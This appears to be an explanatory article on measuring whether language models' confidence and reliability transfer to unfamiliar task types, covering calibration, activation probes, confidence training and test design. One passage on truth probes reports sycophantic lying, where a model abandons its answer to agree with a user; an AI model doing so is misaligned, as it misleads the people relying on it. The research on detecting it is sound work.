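If a model's confidence were a good guide on every task type, a user could act on its confident answers and check the rest, without needing a record of its past performance. The fourth premise of the inference is a similar claim, that a model signals where it is unreliable. Researchers often test this claim with one average over many questions, which can hide failures.

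### How averages mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates and gives each answer one of two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

A model could answer 100 questions, half with 80% confidence and half with 60%, and get 70% of each half right. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but its confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). A user who checked only the 50 less confident answers would find 15 of the 30 errors, the same number expected from checking 50 answers at random.

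Now suppose a model states 90% confidence in everything and works on two task types.

| Task type | Answers | Right | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 900 | 810 | 90% | 0 points |
| References | 100 | 40 | 40% | 50 points |
| Both | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 5 points |

Good calibration on arithmetic hides very poor calibration on references, because arithmetic supplies most of the answers.

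Pooling task types can also make discrimination look better than it is. If a model answered 500 arithmetic questions with 90% accuracy and 500 reference questions with 40% accuracy, and always stated those figures as its confidence, its AUROC would be 0.5 within each type but 0.77 overall. A user could learn from its confidence that it is less reliable on references than on arithmetic, but not which references to check.

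### Asking a model to rate its own answers

Users can ask a model to rate more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 in seven ways. Four ratings concerned competence: effort, ability, understanding and confidence. The other three, drawn from psychological research on emotion, concerned pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals, and they predicted errors poorly.

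Three other models sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. The table shows the AUROC for some of these categories, calculated from the pooled answers of all 12 models. A task can belong to more than one category.

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge, such as coding | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
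| Quick, intuitive judgment | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
| One objective answer | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.736 (effort) |
| Subjective answer | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.630 (effort) |

Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence ratings on recall tasks. This makes sense, since recalling a wrong date takes no more work than recalling the right one. Choosing the best rating for each category raised the AUROC by an average of 0.046 over using confidence for every category, and 0.028 over using effort. Models gave 37.3% of their answers the top confidence rating, 10, and confidence can't separate right from wrong among those answers. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the most favourable end of the scale.

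The 0.856 for factual knowledge probably overstates how well a model can pick out its wrong answers on a single task. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each model on each task, using whichever rating did best, it averaged about 0.73 for factual tasks and 0.64 for conceptual ones. The 0.856 pools easy tasks with hard ones and strong models with weak ones, so some of it may reflect those differences. The ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones better in subject areas whose tasks varied more in difficulty, as one would expect if they partly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

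Another result suggests that an outside model could supply most of this information just by judging the questions, without seeing the answers. On the standard tasks, adding effort to a statistical prediction of errors based on prompt length improved its fit by 0.097, on a scale where Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider 0.2 typically excellent. When the prediction already included Claude Opus 4.7's estimate of how hard each question was for a language model, adding effort improved the fit by only 0.008, though the gain was still statistically significant for most of the models.

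Subjective tasks, such as moral judgments and recognising emotions, were 2.7 points less predictable than objective ones when the researchers analysed each task separately and controlled for accuracy. The researchers didn't test why. One plausible reason is that the answer keys for subjective tasks are less certain. Suppose a model got half its answers right and its ratings perfectly separated the right answers from the wrong ones, but errors in the key caused one answer in ten to be graded wrongly. The measured AUROC would be 0.90 instead of 1. But the gap is small and only 12 of the tasks were subjective, so the gap may partly reflect which tasks the researchers chose.

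Models that give informative ratings before answering don't always decline the right questions. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it attempted right, rising to 41.5% when the prompt also told it to consider effort, ability and confidence first. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% with the same instructions, although its ratings were informative too.

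### Asking a model about a whole task

A user with a new kind of work might instead describe the task and ask the model how well it will do. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using tables of data about subjects such as patients, bank customers and flights. For each row, the models had to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as the patient having diabetes. Unlike most knowledge tasks, these have no certain answer, because two rows with identical entries can have different outcomes.

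The researchers used 31 datasets. They also hid other columns in turn and had the models predict those, which gave 316 tasks in all. They again measured success by AUROC, here how well the predictions separated rows with the outcome from rows without it.

Before a task, each model estimated its skill from a description alone, as a rating from 1 to 5, a rating from 0 to 1, and a forecast of its AUROC. For the smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, these estimates did not correlate with success. GPT-4o's estimates showed some correlation, so more capable models may be better at forecasting their performance, though one model is little evidence for a trend.

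The spread of a model's actual predictions was a better guide, and it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. Models tended to do better on datasets where their estimates varied more from row to row, probably because a model that gives nearly everyone the same risk can't separate high-risk people from low-risk ones. This spread accounted for 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's success between datasets and 27.0% of Llama's. GPT-4o mini's average AUROC was 0.72 over all tasks and 0.84 over those where its estimates had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. There were exceptions, since widely varying predictions can still be wrong.

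Success on one column of a dataset was a poor guide to success on another column. Differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC, and differences between datasets for the other 19%. Many datasets had some tasks with an AUROC above 0.9 and others below 0.5. A company that tested a model on several questions in a customer survey could therefore be badly wrong about how the model would do on the next question.

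This variation arises partly because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUROC by that of a conventional program trained on labelled data, the share of variation that lay between datasets rose to 53%. GPT-4o mini therefore seems better at some subjects than others. But a user usually needs to know how good the predictions will be, not how they compare with the best available method.

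Even on individual rows, the higher a model's AUROC on a task, the better its more extreme estimates indicated which of its predictions were right. Its confidence was therefore least informative on the tasks where it performed worst and users most needed a warning.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

A model might also carry information about its errors that it doesn't put into words. As it processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To look for signs of error, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark the answers, and record the activations h at one layer and token. They then fit a small classifier, called a probe:

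estimated chance that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, as it does in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training chooses w and b so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers often call a probe that works well a "truth direction". Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

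In an early and influential study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict their own success. According to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues' *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the models were worse at this on unfamiliar tasks but still generalised decently.

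Two years later, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe detects errors depends on which part of the output it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most of the information about whether the answer is right is in the activations at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. The table compares the AUROC of a probe at the answer with that of asking the model whether its answer is true. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

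| Model and method | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, asked | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The activations contained much more information about errors than the models' own verdicts did. But the researchers had trained each probe on the same kind of task they tested it on. When they tested probes on a different kind of task, the probes worked only if the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise, the probes did no better than simple measures based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several distinct signals of truth instead of a universal one.

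### Evidence against a shared signal

Later studies mostly found the same limits. Azizian and colleagues at Apple trained probes on seven datasets. Probes trained on any one of three sets of general factual questions also worked on the other two, but probes for biology and maths did not transfer well. Probes trained on six datasets still did clearly worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

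The researchers also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report values close to 0 between the directions for school science, biology and popular misconceptions in two of three small models.

Some detectors that seem to work across tasks may only be recognising which task the model was given. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a test that combines describing structured data, answering questions and summarising. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged all data descriptions and nothing else scored 0.71, while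 the two versions of a leading detector scored 0.73 and 0.75. When the tasks were scored separately, one of those versions got only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. This published benchmark has the same pooling problem as the invented example. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors from this test to a different set of questions, the overall scores were between 0.48 and 0.55, about what guessing would give.

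Transfer can also fail between tasks that use the same facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on statements about two cities. It did much worse on statements about how many cities in a list of five were in Germany. Llama 3.1 8B did have a signal for these counting statements, because a probe trained on them scored 0.82, but a probe trained on the two-city version of the task scored only 0.57 on them.

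### Evidence for a shared signal

A probe may fail to transfer because its training data contain shortcuts, even if the model has a signal that would transfer. For example, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style could not help the probe.

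These probes, trained only on TriviaQA, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons on the new questions, but ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the training labels may not explain the whole difference. All three datasets test factual recall, so the study shows transfer within one task type. The models tested have about two or three billion parameters.

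In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report evidence of wider sharing. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Poulis and colleagues also found some sharing between unlike tasks. At one layer, a probe trained on one-step sums scored an average of 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

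But probes trained on the five kinds of statement almost entirely failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has both general and specific signals, and that a probe trained on one task may pick up a mixture that doesn't transfer.

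Their results also weaken the argument that two tasks have no signal in common if their probes are nearly at right angles. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in thousands of others. Ordinary cosine similarity, which measures the angle between probes, weights all these directions equally, so two probes can look unrelated even when they share everything that affects their predictions. A version weighted by how much activations vary in each direction accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version.

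The failed transfers remain a problem for a user with a new task type. Ying and colleagues showed that one probe can cover many domains when its training data include all of them. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, which is closer to the user's situation, and performance dropped. The two studies also used different material, and a shared signal should be easier to find for statements that a model can easily classify as true or false than for its own mistakes, which often involve facts it doesn't have.

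### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and result. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

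reward = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. For example, if p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

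*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that its training method improves calibration over ordinary reinforcement learning without losing accuracy, both on the kinds of data used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training that rewards only correct answers inherently produces this overconfidence, and that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict, because an adjustment that improves one can worsen the other. The two papers are compatible because the calculation above shows what an ideally trained model would do, but not whether training can reach that point without losing accuracy on the way.

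Other methods have also improved calibration on unfamiliar data. For agents that search the web, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%, and calibration improved both on data like the training set and on other data. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and found that calibration also improved on others. But in both cases the new data involved the same kind of work. Better calibration on a second set of factual questions is only weak evidence that a model will be calibrated when it writes code or reviews a contract.

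Calibration can also transfer without discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model to state more realistic confidence before any reinforcement learning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration gap, familiar data | 34.4 points | 14.2 points |
| Average calibration gap, unfamiliar data | 46.9 points | 25.5 points |
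| AUROC, unfamiliar data | 0.657 | 0.612 |

After fine-tuning, the model was much less overconfident on unfamiliar data but slightly worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The Princeton study of agents likewise found that discrimination improved less consistently than calibration. A model can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence everywhere, but to discriminate better it needs information about which answers are wrong. Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones gave the best overall results. Even after fine-tuning, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so a calibration score from the training tasks would have made the model look more trustworthy on new tasks than it was.

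## How to test whether reliability carries over to a new task type

A model's scores on other work and its stated confidence can both mislead a user about a task type that nobody has measured. The alternative is to test the model. But a badly designed test can also mislead, for example by making reliability seem to carry over when it doesn't. A sound test has seven steps:

1. Decide whether the test should rank models, estimate how often one model will be right, or pick out the right answers.
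2. Define the task types before looking at any scores.
3. Choose measures of reliability that suit the intended use.
4. Choose models from several developers that came out within a few months of each other.
5. Predict scores for a whole task type, and for whole families of models, that played no part in building the prediction.
6. Compare the predictions with two simple baselines, the average difficulty of the task and the general ability of the model.
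7. Ask enough new questions to check the result directly.

### Model effects, task effects and what remains

The baselines in step 6 come from splitting a score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + task effect + model-by-task effect

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the average model. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than the average task. The model-by-task effect is whatever remains, such as a model being unusually good at code for its general level.

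In this invented example, four models have been tested on essays, summaries and code, and a user wants to know how often the models' references will be correct.

| Model | Essays | Summaries | Code | Average of the three | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| Fir | 82% | 78% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Hazel | 78% | 62% | 55% | 65% | 35% |
| Larch | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
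| All models | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

Elm is 10 points above the average model on the three familiar tasks, and references are 20 points harder than those tasks. Adding these effects gives a predicted score of 70 + 10 − 20 = 60%. Elm scores 55%, so its model-by-task effect is −5 points. The next table compares three ways of predicting the last column.

| Model | From its other scores alone | From the task's average difficulty | From difficulty and general ability | Actual | Model-by-task effect |
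|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 80% | 50% | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| Fir | 75% | 50% | 55% | 65% | +10 |
| Hazel | 65% | 50% | 45% | 35% | −10 |
| Larch | 60% | 50% | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| Average error | 20 points | 10 points | 7.5 points | | |

A user who predicts a model's score on references only from its scores on other tasks is off by 20 points on average, mainly because references are harder. Knowing how other models did on references halves the error, and also accounting for the model's general ability reduces it to 7.5 points. A real test would leave each model out of the averages used to predict its score, which would make the last two errors here a third larger.

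The remaining error is the model-by-task effect, which is how far this model departs from the general pattern on this task. A task's difficulty can be estimated from other models' scores, and a model's general ability from its scores on other tasks, but the model-by-task effect can be measured only by testing the model on the same task or a closely related one. Reliability therefore carries over predictably only if these effects are small, and they may be large on a new task even if they were small on familiar ones. In the example, they never exceed 3 points on essays, summaries and code, but they reach 10 points on references and put Fir ahead of Elm. Real effects can be much larger, as with the three agents that scored nearly the same on retail tasks but between 8% and 65% on auto insurance.

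### What the test should answer

The purpose of the test determines which of these effects matter. The task effect makes no difference to how models rank, because a hard task lowers every model's score, but it matters a great deal for predicting how often a model will be right. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the same distinction for language models that grade learners' writing. If a grader takes five points off every response, the ranking stays the same but every score is wrong. Generalizability theory, the statistical method behind this distinction, therefore calculates separate reliability figures for rankings and for scores.

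Average scores can't show whether a particular answer is right. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) had a Claude Opus model estimate other systems' benchmark scores and rate the difficulty of individual questions. On four of five large benchmarks, the estimates accounted for 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but the ratings accounted for only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. A test of single answers therefore has to record, for every question, both whether the answer was right and the proposed warning sign, such as a stated confidence.

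### Task types that mean something

If researchers define task types after seeing the scores, they can group tasks whose scores happened to correlate and then conclude that reliability carries over within the group. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided this by using published categories and assigning each task to one by majority vote among three models.

Grouping tests into sensible categories may not help predict a model's scores. In *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 54 open models from 23 families took text versions of 13 psychological tests. The researchers sorted the tests by origin into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. They left out one model family at a time and used the others to learn how to predict a score on each test from general performance on the other twelve. Adding the model's results on tests from the same group reduced the typical error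 only from 1.563 to 1.515 standard deviations of the other families' average scores, so neither prediction was accurate.

Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.62% of them predicted at least as well as the psychological categories. When they simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those in people, the real grouping beat at least 95% of the random ones in 97 of 100 simulations, so the method could have detected groups that distinct. Anyone who proposes a set of task types can run the same check against random groups.

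A new benchmark may test the same task type as the old one. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used 41 models' results on one maths benchmark to predict which questions they would get right on another, with an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the pair of benchmarks. That is useful for choosing a model for maths, but it is little evidence of whether the same model can supply correct references.

### A measure that constant answers can't pass

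The right measure depends on how the answers will be used. A lawyer who will check every citation may care most about accuracy. A company that sends answers straight to customers also needs to know how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, and whether it is right every time.

A poor measure can reward a model that does no useful work. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe scores:

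F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

Before using any measure, a tester can work out what a model would score by giving the same answer every time or by declining every question. In one safety test, 52.7% of the records were unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, would give the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

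The test conditions also need to match. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how choices at each stage of running a benchmark, such as the wording of the prompt, can change the result. A developer's published score may therefore differ from the score a user measures for the same model.

For agents, the conditions include the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how dependable agent rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. On nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. The model rankings were less dependable because changing the scaffold could change which model ranked higher. A user deploying one system should test that system, while a researcher comparing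 models needs to run each with several scaffolds.

### How a correlation changed from −0.64 to +0.02

Wang and colleagues also tested whether one safety benchmark could stand in for another. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm was +0.02. In their first seven models, it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

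Small samples often produce such results. If two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across n models still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The larger sample wasn't conclusive either. Leaving out one developer at a time produced correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so six of them are not six independent pieces of evidence. Another part of the study used about 19 models, which gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of around 0.62. A test of this size can miss a moderately strong relationship, so finding no significant correlation doesn't show that two abilities are unrelated.

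Restricting a test to models from the same few months makes the sample even smaller, but without the restriction, general progress can make almost any two scores rise together. The result also applies only to models like those in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for predicting performance, points out that an ability that every model has, or that none has, can't explain differences between them. A test of old models could therefore miss an ability that separates new ones.

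### Tasks that are new to one model or to everyone

A task can be new to one model even though other models have already been tested on it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this case by hiding half of each model's benchmark scores and predicting them from the remaining scores. On 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. However, other models' scores on the same benchmarks stayed visible, so the method could use them to estimate how hard each benchmark was.

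When no model has taken the task, a researcher has to estimate its difficulty from its description or questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) left out each of 17 benchmarks in turn and predicted which of its tasks would be hardest. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of only 0.225. A method's success at predicting hidden scores therefore does not show how well it would work on a task that no model has tried.

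Languages provide a clear test of what can be predicted about a model's performance. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates in 15 languages, so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. They left out each language in turn and predicted open models' scores in it from model size, whether the model reasoned before answering, how much web text exists in the language, and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English.

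| Prediction for an unseen language | Typical error | Error after testing ten templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all models | 3.2 points | 2.38 points |
| Score of one particular model | 5.98 points | 4.19 points |

Language features accounted for 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the model-by-language variation. Researchers can thus predict quite well that Marathi will be harder than German, but much less well which models will do unusually badly in Marathi. In the worst case, the method predicted that Apertus-70B would get 75% of the English problems right, but it got 23%. Several large models also scored far below their predicted scores in Estonian.

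The prediction was still useful, since its error for one model was 39% smaller than that of a simple average. But the arithmetic problems were the same in every language. Switching from arithmetic to legal advice would change the task itself, and could well produce larger model-by-task effects than switching languages.

Some of the model-by-task effect may be predictable from other information. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* first predicted each system's benchmark scores from two general factors based on its other results. Adding a language model's estimate of each score cut the squared error by 42%, so the estimates must have contained information that the factors missed, perhaps about the kind of work a developer had built the system for. A model's ratings of its own ability could be another predictor, if researchers test them on new task types too.

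### Why more task types help more than more questions

A researcher with a limited budget can ask many questions of one type or fewer questions of several types. Suppose the aim is to rank models by their general ability. The variance of the error in each model's average is roughly:

(model-by-task variance ÷ number of task types) + (question variance ÷ number of questions)

Asking more questions of the same type reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but not the model-by-task effects, which are each model's particular strengths and weaknesses across task types. If these effects have the same variance as the models' overall abilities, even an unlimited number of questions on one task type gives a ranking reliability of only 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Nine task types would raise the limit to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

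Hardy and colleagues estimated that, for real agents, spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Their full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71. Adding unlimited tasks to Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty came from the scaffolds.

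They then checked their estimates of general ability against four benchmarks they hadn't used in the analysis. The estimates agreed with the models' rankings on these benchmarks better than a plain average of the models' scores did, with a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Better rankings improve the general-ability baseline but don't remove the model-by-task effect, so a particular model may still do much worse on a new task than its rank suggests.

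### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is meant to predict success on individual questions from the abilities they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields, how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model uses the guides to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more for each demand. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

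A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is likely to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. Each program learned from 16,108 rated questions which combinations of demands led that model to fail.

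They compared this with two other methods that used the text of the question. One was a version of Llama trained to predict success, and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table shows the average AUROC over 15 models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
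| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they outperformed it on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only new questions from familiar tasks would have missed this difference and expected the embeddings to work on new benchmarks, where they did no better than guessing.

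Microsoft's *ADeLe* announcement reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure seems to come from an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on new questions from known tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o fell to 0.83.

The results may also overstate how well the method predicts single answers, since each AUROC pools easy tasks with hard ones. The obvious baseline, a model's average accuracy, scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success. A harder baseline would be how often other models got the same question right. Comparing the method with that would show whether the ratings capture anything specific to one model.

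ADeLe worked less well for reasoning models on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few of their questions were hard enough to make strong models fail. If so, the published ratings would be even less informative about today's much stronger models until researchers add harder questions. The scales also cover only text, and the 63 tasks came from only 20 benchmarks.

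### How many questions a direct test needs

Because predictions leave the model-by-task effect uncertain, a user with an important task still has to test the model on it. A perfect result on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is wrong with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n questions is:

(1 − p)^n

A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 questions without an error. So a model that makes no errors on 300 questions could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 requests a month could get about 100 wrong answers.

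| Questions answered without error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the model makes one error, a test needs 473 questions instead of about 300 to support the same 1% limit. With two errors it needs 628.

When errors are common, a test usually aims to estimate how often they occur. The standard error of a measured accuracy p is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of questions. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the true figure could easily be from 61% to 79%. Narrowing the range to 3 points either side of the score takes about 900 questions.

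These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a model may fail five questions about the same contract for one reason. A common correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If 300 questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 300 ÷ 3 = 100 independent ones. An error-free test would then support an upper limit of roughly 3% on the error rate, instead of 1%. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the ADeLe paper, cite earlier research showing that allowing for correlated results can change the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

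Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing new ones. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching, ran each of its 1,000 tasks three times. Differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance in a model's overall score, so further repeats could have removed at most 15% of it. Repeats are still needed to measure consistency.

A small direct test is more useful in combination with a prediction. Suppose the baselines predict a score of 60%, and model-by-task effects on similar tasks are typically about 10 points. The user then asks 50 questions and the model gets 40% right, with a standard error of 6.9 points. Weighting each figure by 1 ÷ (its error)² gives:

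(60 × 0.010 + 40 × 0.021) ÷ (0.010 + 0.021) = about 46%

The test gets about twice as much weight as the prediction because it is more precise. The prediction would get less weight if model-by-task effects were larger. Enevoldsen and colleagues saw a similar benefit in real data, where testing just ten templates in a new language reduced their error for a particular model by nearly a third.

### Leaked questions and selected benchmarks

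A model's training data may include the test questions. The model will then do unusually well on that benchmark, which looks like a positive model-by-task effect but won't help with a user's own work. Testers can reduce the risk by writing new questions, using material created after the model was trained, or changing the details of old questions.

Models can score lower on changed questions even if the originals never leaked into their training data. Across 705 combinations of model and language, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that scores were 3.14 points lower on new versions of the arithmetic problems than on the originals. The gap was 1.7 points in English and 5.5 in Russian, although the figures for single languages are imprecise. Memorisation should have produced an especially large gap in English, because the original problems were in English and have been public for years. The new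 versions may instead have been somewhat harder.

Developers can also make a model look more reliable by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 8 points. On average, its best result will be about 12 points above that level. A reader who sees only the best result might expect similar performance on other tasks.

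Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. As a result, readers often can't compare two models on the same test. This doesn't prove that developers hid bad results, since they may have good reasons for using different benchmarks, such as releasing models for different purposes. Baack and colleagues also found that developers sometimes described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, which is another reason to define task types independently.

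A shared benchmark may cover very little of its subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the bias tests in recent releases and finds that those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included only one, BBQ. A good BBQ score can't show whether a model would be equally fair in a different kind of task. A user can avoid relying on developers' choices by choosing the benchmarks in advance and counting every result, including the missing ones.

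### Tasks whose answers are hard to check

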